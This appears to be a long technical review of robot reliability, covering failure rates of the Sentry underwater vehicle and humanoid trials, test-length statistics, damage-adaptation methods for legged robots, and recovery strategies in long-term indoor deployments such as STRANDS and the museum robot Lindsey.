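| No issues before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted during the dive | 24 | 5.4% |

Thierauf and Scheutz call any departure from the plan a failure event. By that definition, 192 dives had at least one, yet 421 dives met their main scientific goals. The vehicle averaged one dive with a failure event about every 28 hours, close to the 24 hours for the ground robots in 2004, but only one aborted dive every 225 hours. Comparisons between robots mean little unless both records use the same definition of failure.

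The high success rate also reflects human help. The onboard software resolved some problems and operators resolved others, but the published totals do not separate the two.

### Cause, condition and effect

Carlson and colleagues had sorted failures by whether they were physical or human in origin, how badly they affected the mission, and whether people could repair them in the field. Thierauf and Scheutz wanted a classification that a robot could use when nobody could reach it, and theirs describes each failure event along three dimensions.

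Failures may come from hardware, software, the environment or human error. Sentry's records include devices that failed under pressure, duplicate processes that kept critical sensor data from the navigation system, contact with the seabed, and survey points that planners had entered in the wrong place.

The condition describes how the failure relates to some state of the robot or its surroundings. It includes whether the failure is constant or intermittent, whether it comes before, during or after that state, and whether the state causes it or only coincides with it. For example, a sensor that always stops working partway through a dive may have flooded at depth, but someone may also have configured it to switch off after a certain time, in which case a better seal would not help.

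The effect may be abortive, deviative or degradative. An abortive effect ends the mission. A deviative effect means an action did not lead to the expected state, as when a vehicle drifts off its line after losing a thruster. A degradative effect has not yet noticeably changed the robot's behaviour but may do so later. For example, poor line following can drain the battery faster than planned and leave too little charge for the end of the mission.

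Sentry's dive 510 shows how the scheme works and where it requires judgement. A methane sensor mounted outside the vehicle caused more drag on one side than the other, which made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 m/s. It surveyed all the planned altitudes, but its tracks wandered. The condition is a speed above 0.6 m/s and the effect is deviative. The cause could be hardware, because of the drag, or human error, because somebody chose where to mount the sensor. It could also be software, because a controller tuned for the extra drag might have coped.

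The operators did not need to settle this to limit the speed on the following surveys. A planner could find the same remedy if it knew that the failure occurred only at higher speeds, so knowing when a failure occurs may be more useful to a robot than knowing its cause. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a similar case, in which a power channel overwhelms the rest of the electrical system whenever it is on. A robot that had learned this connection could leave the channel off, or explain to its operators why it could not do a task that required the channel. Thierauf and Scheutz leave the monitoring and reasoning software that would do this to future work.

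### How language models labelled the dives

To save time, Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to classify hundreds of dive reports. Each model answered fixed questions about the operators' account of each dive, such as whether the mission had succeeded and which of the four kinds of cause was responsible. The models' answers matched fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves.

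Some disagreements came from the definition of failure. When GPT-4o reported a failure and Claude a success, the vehicle had met its goals despite a problem. The researchers thought Claude's classification was correct, but they wanted to count the problem too. They asked Claude whether each success included a deviation that somebody or something had corrected, and counted those that did as failure events. The count of 24 aborted dives is more certain than the figure of 192, which depends on this choice.

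People reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed, so they could not catch a mistake that both models made. Neither people nor models could recover from the reports anything the operators had failed to notice or record. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that finding the cause of a failure generally requires access to the system while it is running.

The causes are also less well documented than the outcomes. According to the paper, which gives no exact shares, mechanical and electrical failures were the most common, but no single kind of cause accounted for a majority. Most failures were intermittent, such as program crashes followed by automatic restarts, or gaps in navigation when a sensor was out of range. This is a problem for the classical theory of diagnosis, since the General Diagnostic Engine excluded intermittent faults.

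### What these rates mean for a month alone

Suppose a robot with Sentry's abort rate had to work for 30 days, or 720 hours. At a constant failure rate, its chance of finishing without an abort would be e^(−720/225), or about 4%. The table shows the same calculation for the other records.

| Record | Mean hours between failures | Chance of 8 hours without one | Chance of 720 hours without one |
|---|---|---|---|
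| Carlson and Murphy, 13 ground robots | 8 | 37% | Practically zero |
| Carlson and colleagues, 15 ground robots | 24 | 72% | Practically zero |
| Sentry, dives with a failure event | 28 | 75% | Practically zero |
| Sentry, aborted dives | 225 | 97% | 4% |

An eight-hour shift is therefore a weak test, because a robot that fails once every 24 hours on average will still complete nearly three in four shifts without failing. To have a 90% chance of completing the month without a failure, a robot would need an MTBF of about 6,800 hours, which is 30 times Sentry's.

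The 4% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 24 aborts. If aborts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the MTBF is about 150 to 350 hours, and the chance of a month without an abort ranges from about 1% to 13%.

The assumption of a constant rate is a larger source of doubt. Sentry's dives averaged about 12 hours, and between dives the crew could inspect and service the vehicle on deck. Without that servicing, worn parts and draining batteries would probably stop it sooner than the formula predicts. But if many aborts came from mistakes in preparing a dive, a month-long mission would have fewer of them because it has only one launch. The totals cannot show which effect is stronger.

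### How long a test has to be

An operator may want evidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours. The simplest test is to run it and see whether it fails. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT reaches ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a failure, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

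Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running for a single robot. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Even if Sentry had never aborted a dive, its 5,400 hours would have shown only that it aborted less than once in 1,800 hours.

A fleet of one hundred robots could collect the hours in 12.5 days, provided that they are all alike, fail independently and work in the conditions of the intended job. But no robot would have run for longer than 12.5 days, so the test would not reveal the hospital robot's timestamp defect, which appears after 24.9 days. The rule assumes that an hour in the first week is as risky as an hour in the tenth, whereas much of the work on long-term autonomy deals with risks that change over time.

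The hardware and software must also stay the same throughout the test. Strictly, any update that could affect failures restarts the count, and developers of learning robots may update them every few days. Someone must notice every failure, too. If the robots' own monitors count the failures, any failure they cannot detect is recorded as a success.

### Humanoids on shift in 2026

The published trials of humanoid robots are short by this standard. Figure's whole deployment at BMW lasted about 1,250 operating hours. If nothing had broken, that could have supported a claim of less than one failure in about 420 hours, but the robots' forearms broke.

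Other makers have published shorter runs with more striking numbers. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) describes one such run. By the rule of three, eight hours without an error show only, with 95% confidence, that the robot errs less than once every 2.7 hours. In June, AGIBOT (2026) reported on a six-day livestream of several of its robots working in quality inspection at a tablet factory in Nanchang. It said they performed 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99%.

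A robot that works quickly can fail often despite a high success rate per task. At 99.99%, about six of the 64,828 tasks failed, or roughly one every ten hours of operation. That may be excellent for a factory, where a worker can put a tablet back in place, but it is no better than the ground robots' 24 hours if each failure stops the robot. The announcement does not make clear what happened after the failed tasks. The robots were also idle for more than half of the 144 hours in the six-day period, which left plenty of time for maintenance.

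Another release from the company, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, reports more than 140 hours of cumulative operation with a downtime loss below 4%. If this means the line was available more than 96% of the time, its availability was far higher than the 54% of the early ground robots. But availability depends on how quickly people fix faults as well as how often faults occur. A robot that stops for one minute after every 24 minutes of work is available 96% of the time, and so is one that stops for an hour after every 24 hours of work, but the first would be useless without an attendant. The release mentions "minimal human intervention" but does not give the number of interventions.

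### A day in a shop

Agibot's 24-hour trial in a Shanghai convenience store was a harder test, because customers moved about and changed their orders. The company itself counted the total of 1,730 tasks, according to 孙 and 游 (2026) in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*. An enthusiastic account, 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), breaks the total down into 683 customer greetings, 369 items fetched or delivered, 277 restocking patrols, 147 coffees, 128 table cleanings and 126 breakfast orders. Greetings, which require little or no handling of objects, made up 39% of the total.

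The organisers put the six robots on trial as if they were new employees, assessing their time on duty, the number of services they provided, their work across four shifts and their customer ratings. Four passed, while the cleaning robot and the robot that patrolled the shelves failed. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) states that four finished, which misleadingly suggests that the other two broke down.

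茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026) lists what went wrong. The shelf robot waited for instructions instead of filling gaps on its own. The cleaning robot mistook a table's wood grain for coffee stains and scrubbed it repeatedly. It also nearly threw away a customer's food (新智元 reports that it did), and later left the shop when the trash can was full. The robots that passed made mistakes too. One tore a steamed bun and dropped a corn cob, and the coffee robot failed to update order statuses during a busy period.

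None of these reports attributes a mistake to a broken part. Most of the mistakes look like behavioural failures or missing knowledge, which a diagnosis program with a model of motors and sensors would not have explained. The table-cleaning robot's arm moved as commanded, but the robot mistook the wood grain for a stain. If it had compared the result of its repeated scrubbing with what it expected, the unchanged mark might have been a clue.

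Even a generous estimate of the error rate is high. Six robots working for 24 hours give at most 144 robot-hours. Journalists reported six errors, involving the tabletop, the food, the trash can, the bun, the corn and the order status. That is one error every 24 robot-hours, and the journalists probably did not list them all. The robots may also have had help, because technical experts were on hand as "mentors", although no human manager was in the shop during the night shift.

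### Eight hours at Xiaomi, and 40,000 for an industrial arm

The electronics and car maker Xiaomi tested its humanoids on a shorter and more repetitive job, an eight-hour shift sorting parts at its electric-vehicle factory. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that the robots' task success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. According to Neely, two robots worked the shift with no reported malfunctions, but Xiaomi would not disclose how many parts they sorted.

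Without that number, nobody can calculate how often a robot failed at its work. If a robot handled one part a minute at the success rate reported for July, it would fail about ten times in a shift even if its motors and computers ran perfectly. Two robots running for eight hours without a malfunction rule out only hardware malfunction rates above about one per five robot-hours.

*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) lists manufacturers' claims that industrial robot arms run for 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or roughly 4.6 to 11.4 years of continuous running. Even the lowest figure would give an arm a 98% chance of completing 720 hours without a failure. Demonstrating 40,000 hours between failures by the rule of three would take 120,000 failure-free hours, so such claims need data from many arms or a calculation from the failure rates of their parts.

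Sickler, who worked for a company that sold robot software, was sceptical of the claims and pointed out that whole workcells, which include the gripper, sensors and parts feeder as well as the arm, may be less reliable than their users want. An arm bolted to the floor also has an easier job than a humanoid, because it can repeat the same movements in surroundings that engineers have arranged for it. Manufacturers normally count only breakdowns of the machine when they calculate MTBF, so they would not record a failure for an arm that moves correctly but drops every part, or for the robot that scrubbed the wood grain.

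## Adapting to damage without identifying it, 2006 to 2026

The failure records show that causes of failure vary widely from one robot to another, so designers are unlikely to foresee them all. But a damaged robot may not need to identify the cause to adapt. A six-legged robot that loses a leg could look for a way to walk on the other five without working out which leg is gone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a family of methods that rest on this assumption.

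Some damage is also hard to sense. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) gives the example of a broken leg in which every motor and sensor still works. The joints turn as commanded and the encoder readings match, but the foot no longer reaches the ground.

### A robot that models its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot made a movement and recorded how it tilted, and its program generated 15 candidate models of the body to explain the readings. The program then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, tried it on the real robot and used the result to improve the models. After 16 such movements, it used the most accurate model to plan a gait.

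The General Diagnostic Engine chose its measurements in much the same way. Bongard and his colleagues compared their program with two versions that chose movements at random, running each 30 times. With the same number of movements and a similar amount of computing, the program that looked for disagreement was more likely to infer the correct body structure.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed the cycle from its best model, found that the leg was shorter and planned a new gait. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements, during which a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

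This robot still diagnosed itself, although it inferred a body shape instead of picking a fault from a list. After the damage, the program kept the layout of the body fixed and varied only the sizes of the limbs, so the model could represent a missing foot but not a motor without power.

The T-Resilience algorithm requires less diagnosis. It keeps a model of the intact robot and learns to avoid behaviours that perform differently on the real robot than in the model. If every gait that relies on one leg performs worse than the model predicts, the robot ends up with gaits that hardly use that leg, without identifying it as broken.

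### A map of ways to walk

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. It prepares thousands of gaits in advance and, when the robot's performance drops, tries a few of them without trying to find the damage.

Their robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for measuring its speed. Its gaits had 36 adjustable settings, too many to search on a damaged robot. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each leg's share could take five values from 0% to 100%, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 types of gait.

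A program fills in a map of these types, using a simulation of the undamaged robot:

1. It generates 400 random gaits and simulates each for five seconds, recording the distance covered and the time each leg spends on the ground.
2. It stores each gait under its type, unless the map already holds a faster gait of that type.
3. It copies a randomly chosen gait from the map, changes some settings at random, simulates the result and stores it by the same rule.
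4. It repeats the third step until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

This took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but it only has to be done once for each robot design. The maps held about 13,000 gaits each. Many were slow, such as the fastest of those that barely use the left middle leg. An intact robot would never choose that gait, but it may be the best one available if that leg breaks.

The speeds in the map are for an undamaged robot, so a Gaussian process corrects them after each trial. This is a statistical model that gives an expected value and an uncertainty for every point, on the assumption that nearby points have similar values. After t trials, the expected speed of gait type x is

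μ_t(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p),

where P(x) is the speed in the map, m lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and p lists the speeds the map gave for them. K describes how similar those gaits are to one another, with an allowance for measurement noise, and k describes how similar each is to x.

After one trial, each gait's expected speed is corrected by roughly the error in that trial multiplied by the gait's similarity to the one tested, so a bad trial mainly lowers the expected speed of similar gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s and the robot reaches only 0.05. With the researchers' settings, a gait that differs from the tested one by 25 percentage points in one leg's ground time has a similarity of about 0.75, so its expected speed falls by 0.19 m/s. If the difference is 100 percentage points, the similarity is only 0.06 and the fall is less than 0.02 m/s.

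The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

μ_t(x) + κσ_t(x),

where σ_t(x) is the uncertainty and κ sets how strongly the robot favours gaits it knows little about. Cully and colleagues used a low κ of 0.05 for walking because the simulations had already done most of the exploring.

The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest expected speed in the map. Trials that are slower than expected lower this target. For example, if the best gait so far reaches 0.21 m/s and the highest expected speed has fallen to 0.23 m/s, the robot stops, because 90% of 0.23 is 0.207. If no gait meets the target, the search stops after 20 trials, which happened in only two of 240 runs.

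### How well the six-legged robot recovered

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait in which the legs move in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median speed after adaptation | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.26–0.36 m/s |
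| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.18–0.31 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.18–0.26 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.17–0.26 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.12–0.24 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.21–0.33 m/s |

In the four damaged conditions, adaptation took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. Nine in ten runs took between 3 and 16 trials, and between 24 and 134 seconds.

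The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was not designed for a damaged robot. A more demanding comparison is the 0.32 m/s that the same method achieved on the intact robot. The robot kept 75% of that speed with a shortened leg and 53% with two legs missing, which is still a good recovery for about a minute of adaptation.

The method does not need to diagnose the damage, but it does need to detect that the robot has slowed down. The robot has to measure its own speed, and a person has to decide how large a drop should start the search for a new gait. A steep slope could also start the search, which may be useful because the same procedure found faster gaits for slopes in simulation.

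### Policies that train with broken motors

A robot that loses a motor halfway down a staircase can't spend a minute on trials. Other researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train robots to adapt while they walk. They train a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, by rewarding it for walking well in simulation. If motors fail at random during training, the policy must learn to walk whether or not all of them work.

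Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, trained a single fault-tolerant policy for a simulated four-legged robot. The policy needed no separate program to detect failures and switch policies. *Saving the Limping* (2022) reports that a real four-legged robot could walk with one joint locked, but for safety the researchers tested only forward movement.

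*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) used a much heavier robot, the 68 kg Kyon. In each simulated episode, one of its 12 joints weakened at a random moment. The joint kept a quarter of its torque in early episodes, and less in later ones as the policy improved. A second network, used only in training to evaluate the policy, received the true state of every joint. The policy received only readings available on the real robot, but training pushed its internal summary of them to match the second network's summary.

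Adding one reading from a fiftieth of a second earlier brought most of the benefit of memory. This makes sense because a joint without power can be at a normal angle but does not move as commanded. The policy often switched to a three-legged gait after a knee failure, but could still use the leg after a hip failure. The real robot kept walking on flat ground after its left rear knee lost power, but Gravina and colleagues report no success rate.

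Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, tested a wider range of damage on real robots. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and can use up to about 18 seconds of past experience, including earlier falls. It then controlled commercial robots that it had never trained on:

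- When the researchers locked one knee of a walking Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two to three seconds.
- After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first and then learned to walk on the stumps. The paper's main text gives the time as seven to eight seconds, but a caption says tens of seconds.
- A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

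Training had included neither three-legged robots nor severed legs. These times are far shorter than the six-legged robot's 66 seconds, but they come from individual demonstrations without success rates, while Cully and colleagues reported 240 runs. The policy's measured results come from simulation, where it scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal on ten unfamiliar but intact robots. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99.

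Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Forward Prediction Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Legged Robots*, also report a policy that adapts to locked joints without having been trained on them. The policy predicts the robot's next state and compares the prediction with what happens, much as a diagnosis program uses a residual.

### The cost of trying things out

A damaged robot that experiments may damage itself further. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* that Intelligent Trial and Error has nothing to stop a robot from attempting harmful behaviours. They added safety constraints to the search and tested it on a simulated, damaged humanoid that had to crawl as fast as possible. The constrained version made fewer unsafe trials and found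 faster safe ways to crawl. Learned policies also reduce the risk, because most of the falls happen in simulation, but the robot without ankle motors still had to fall before it could walk.

A gait that works in a five-second trial may fail later, and each trial has to start wherever the last one left the robot. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses both problems on a simulated six-legged robot. The method predicts how each gait will perform over about 12 seconds. Cully and colleagues add the uncertainty to the expected performance, but Kim's method subtracts it, so a damaged robot favours gaits whose performance it can predict more reliably.

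Kim tested 108 cases of severed, broken and locked legs, scoring gaits from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The final gaits scored 0.106 higher on average than those from a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, and the share of very poor results was 27.8 percentage points lower. The evidence mostly suggests that the improvement came from the caution about uncertain gaits, as it is unclear whether the longer predictions helped. Scores remained low for severed and broken legs.

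Adaptation was not always worthwhile, either. With a locked leg, the robot's original gait still worked fairly well. Searching for a better one improved the final score by 0.098, but the average score over the whole recovery fell by 0.035, a drop that could be due to chance. A damaged robot that can still walk adequately and has only a few metres to go should perhaps keep its original gait. Kim's final test of each gait lasted three seconds, so it provides little evidence of whether a robot could use that gait for a month.

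### When no prepared behaviour works

A robot can't choose a behaviour that is not in its map. Cully and colleagues found this limit with an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged the arm in 14 ways and ran 15 trials for each. The arm reached the bin every time with 12 of the types of damage, but only 60% and 80% of the time with the other two, because the movements it needed were not in the map. The researchers suggest describing behaviours in more detail, which would make the map more varied but would also require more computation.

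Training LocoFormer on random bodies is a stronger answer, since the policy coped with damage that was not included in training. But this training can't restore physical ability that the robot has lost. Legged robots have many joints and can often do without one, whereas the two-wheeled delivery robot has no spare motor. A new gait also won't help a robot that has stopped because the door is locked, and a search based on speed would find only that every gait fails.

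### Whether it helps to name the fault

A robot that can adapt without a diagnosis may still adapt better with one. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify which legs had failed, and trained a specialised part of the policy, called an expert, for each condition. They compared this approach with a single policy on 8,192 simulated Go2 robots, each with no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg or two failed hind legs.

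The experts earned higher rewards in the damaged conditions, and their advantage was largest when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag itself. Even experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single policy with 128. A real Go2 crossed rocky ground on three legs and dragged itself over flat ground on two, but Turrisi and colleagues give no scores for these tests.

This is good evidence that one policy can struggle to learn very different ways of moving. It is weaker evidence for diagnosis in general, because the experiment had only four conditions, with an expert for each. Covering more faults would require more training, and a fault outside the list would still activate one of the existing experts.

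A more practical objection is that an unidentified fault may go unrepaired. Avižienis and colleagues warned that redundancy can hide faults, and a policy that compensates smoothly for a weak motor may likewise hide the problem until the motor fails completely. Compensation also puts more strain on healthy parts. When a 68 kg robot stands on three legs instead of four, the average load on each leg rises from 17 kg to about 23 kg. If the robot reports only that it is walking slowly, a technician won't know which spare part to bring.

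One reply is that the robot can adapt first and leave the diagnosis for later. A robot that can still walk may be able to reach a workshop, where people have better instruments and more time. Its attempts to adapt also provide clues about the fault. When Cully and colleagues removed the left middle leg, many of the gaits that the corrected map still rated as fast were those that used that leg least. A technician could suspect that leg from this pattern, but could not tell whether a motor had burned out or a cable had come loose.

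## Robots left running for weeks: restarts, retries and help from bystanders, 2010 to 2023

A chair in the way, a program crash or a dropped wireless connection stops a robot in an office or museum far more often than serious physical damage does. Engineers who left indoor robots running for long periods mostly handled these problems without diagnosing them, by having the robot restart the program, retry the movement or ask somebody nearby for a push.

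### From an office marathon to 1,000 kilometres

Willow Garage's wheeled robot PR2 drove 26.2 miles (42 km) around the company's office in about 30 hours. In *The Office Marathon*, Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues (2010) count the run as free of human intervention, although the robot had to email somebody to plug in its charger. They also report that people crowded round the robot and deliberately cornered it.

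The PR2 planned its routes on a map of obstacles, and it got stuck when the map showed no way out. Sometimes the map was simply out of date, for example because a person had walked away while the laser was pointing elsewhere. The robot therefore took increasingly drastic steps:

1. It erased obstacles more than 3 metres away, apart from those on its original map.
2. It turned on the spot to look around again.
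3. It erased everything outside the circle it needed for turning.
4. It turned on the spot once more.
5. It gave up on that destination.

These steps help when the map is wrong but not when the obstacle is real. At a half-closed door, the robot's long-range planner treated the robot as a circle and chose a path that the robot, given its actual shape, could not follow. The robot struggled in the doorway until a time limit expired. It also could not reliably detect that it was stuck, because a test based on wheel movement gave too many false alarms.

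Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots drove much farther, in much shorter runs. Four of these wheeled robots escorted visitors and carried objects around office buildings, driving 1,006 km between 2011 and 2014. Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report 3,199 runs totalling 1,279.5 hours, an average of 24 minutes and 0.31 km per run.

The CoBots have no arms, so they asked people for help with anything that needed hands. If nobody responded, they emailed the developers. One robot sent an email after waiting more than five minutes at the lifts. Another time, somebody in the building had blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The developers responded by making the robots drive more slowly past that person's office to reduce the noise, a remedy that diagnosing the robot's parts would not have suggested.

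In 3,003 of the runs (94%), no operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. The other runs needed 222 corrections, or one for every 5.8 hours of operation. At that rate, a robot driving continuously for 30 days would need about 125. Biswas and Veloso point out that more than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre, largely because an operator had entered the wrong starting position. One long run would have fewer such mistakes. But the average run was only 0.31 km, so most corrections would probably have come within the first half-kilometre whatever their cause.

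### How STRANDS reached 28 days

The STRANDS project aimed to make single runs as long as possible. Its robots patrolled an office in Tewkesbury, England, for the security company G4S. At a care home in Vienna, they guided visitors and gave out information. The robots could work for 12 hours on one charge and return to a charging dock by themselves.

*The STRANDS Project* uses two measures. Total system lifetime is how long the robot stays available for autonomous work. The count starts again after a failure the robot cannot recover from, or when an expert has to intervene unasked. Help that a user on site can easily give, such as a push, does not end a run. A robot could achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, so the project also measured the autonomy percentage:

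autonomy percentage = 100 × (time spent on tasks) / (time allowed for autonomous operation).

The allowed time was usually office hours. Neither measure covers how well the robot did its tasks.

| Deployment | Longest run | Number of runs | Autonomy percentage | Tasks completed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, 2014 | 7 days 3 hours | 18 | 38.8% | 1,985 | 27.9 km |
| Security, 2014 | 6 days 19 hours | 18 | 18.3% | 963 | 20.6 km |
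| Care, 2015 | 15 days 6 hours | 5 | 53.5% | 865 | 23.4 km |
| Security, 2015 | 28 days | 2 | 51.1% | 4,631 | 44.3 km |

In 2014, the team aimed for 15 days and reached seven. Most runs ended because the project's own software crashed or because programs locked up while waiting for one another, as Remote Agent's executive did on Deep Space One. The average run lasted about 28 hours in 2014 and almost nine days in 2015.

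The team achieved this mostly through ordinary software engineering. Each program checked that the programs it depended on were running before it used them, and handled its own errors so that they did not spread. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting a robot's programs, relaunched any that crashed. Monitors restarted programs that published data too slowly. Most subsystems ran only when the robot needed them, which gave them less time to fail. A server also tested the software on recorded data and in simulation.

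Whenever the robot docked to charge, the software reset its position estimate to the dock's known location, so errors could build up only during a single trip. The reset works whether the error comes from a slipping wheel, a drifting gyroscope or a crowd blocking the laser, but only if the robot can still find its way back to the dock.

Seven runs ended in 2015. Bugs in the project's own software ended two, faults in other software or hardware ended four, and a decorator ended the seventh by switching the robot off. The 28-day run, two days short of the target, ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Once the team's own software had become more reliable, most of the remaining problems came from sources such as USB drivers, power cables and networks.

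### Recovering 900 times

A robot that gets stuck away from its dock eventually runs out of power, so the STRANDS team put much of its effort into navigation. The robot moved along a hand-built network of places and connecting paths, which kept it out of known trouble spots. A program monitored each movement and, if the movement failed, worked through a list of recoveries for that type of failure.

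| Failure, 2015 deployments | Recoveries | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people for a push, by voice and on the screen, until free | 325 | 177 (54%) |
| No valid path | Wait and retry, then reverse to the last good position, then ask people for help until free | 1,700 | 707 (42%) |
| Stuck on carpet | Send higher speeds to the motors | 263 | 16 (6%) |

When the robot's bumper was pressed, a hardware switch cut off the motors, so it had to ask for help at once. If it could not find a path, it first cleared temporary obstacles from its map and tried again, much as the PR2 did. If that failed, it pointed its head camera backwards and reversed the way it had come.

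A recovery counted as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. The table counts attempts, and a single incident could include several failed attempts before one worked, so the 993 failed attempts to find a path do not mean that the robot was stranded 993 times. On average, the robot made 2.4 attempts for each success after a path failure and 16 for each success on carpet.

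The robots made 900 successful recoveries in about 68 km, or one every 75 metres. None of the seven runs is listed as ending because a robot was stuck, so the recoveries, with people's help, must eventually have worked nearly every time. The low success rate per attempt was good enough because a robot usually loses little by trying again. But the 28-day record depended on having people around. About a third of failures in STRANDS eventually needed human help, according to a later account co-written by one of the STRANDS researchers.

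### What museum visitors would do for a robot

Lindsey is a robot that guides visitors around an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (HRI is human-robot interaction), by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, analyses its failures from January 2019 to October 2022. Over its whole deployment, which began in 2018, Lindsey had driven more than 1,300 km in over 446 days of autonomous operation. It asked visitors for help with five kinds of failure.

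| Failure | Help requested | Cases | Helped successfully | Helped without success | Not helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | A slight push | 3,525 | 3,220 (91%) | 0 | 305 |
| Emergency button pressed | Release the button | 340 | 166 (49%) | 0 | 174 |
| Stuck near an obstacle | Drag the robot clear | 1,631 | 706 (43%) | 379 | 546 |
| Lost its position | Ask staff to return it to its dock | 121 | 7 (6%) | 32 | 82 |
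| In an area closed to the robot | Ask staff to push it out | 44 | 0 | 15 | 29 |

Nobody helped in two-thirds of the localisation failures. The contrast with bumper failures is partly due to the effort involved. A visitor can push a robot in a second without knowing what is wrong, but to help a lost robot they have to find a member of staff to move it across the museum. Del Duchetto and colleagues also suggest that people understand simple requests more easily.

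The definitions of success account for some of the rest. After a bumper press, Lindsey's software blocked the motors until it sensed a push. The researchers counted every such push as a success, since the robot could move again at once. After a localisation failure, they counted help as successful only if the robot could navigate again before its current task ended. If staff returned the robot to its dock after that, the help would not have counted, even though the robot would have recovered its position.

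The STRANDS robots, whose figure for bumper presses was 54%, also asked for a push, but the push had to keep them out of trouble for a minute or a metre. People also had to move them clear of the obstruction, whereas Lindsey needed only a nudge as a signal to continue. The STRANDS and Lindsey figures therefore do not show that museum visitors are more helpful than office workers.

Visitors released the emergency button in only 49% of cases, although doing so is about as easy as pushing a robot, so effort alone does not explain whether they helped. Perhaps they were reluctant to touch an emergency control, or thought that somebody had pressed it for a reason. A designer who relies on bystanders should probably test each request separately, since success with one is weak evidence of success with another.

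### TritonBot's faults

*Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) describes the first month of work for TritonBot, a robot receptionist and tour guide at the University of California San Diego. In February 2018, TritonBot shared the job with a similar robot, BoxBot. They worked for 108.7 hours over 18 days, with a student nearby in case of an emergency. Of 1,722 attempts to drive to a location, 97.4% succeeded, and people in the way caused most of the failures.

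The hardware faults included a loose wheel, a USB camera that the computer often failed to recognise, and batteries that lasted only ten minutes after BoxBot had drained them too deeply. Rebooting the computer restored the camera, but the fault returned about every three days until the team switched to another camera model.

The wireless connection also failed about once every three days, as the robot moved between access points. A program solved this by checking the connection every minute and resetting it when necessary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic Reliability Engineering*, add that losing the network could lock the developers out, because nearly everything depended on the robot's one computer.

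The program controlling TritonBot's behaviour froze three times while waiting for a logging service that only recorded data. The team had assumed the logging service was reliable because it rarely failed. The frozen program broke the first of two rules the team had tried to follow to make restarts safe: every program should tolerate the temporary absence of any other, and restarting a program should always return it to a clean state.

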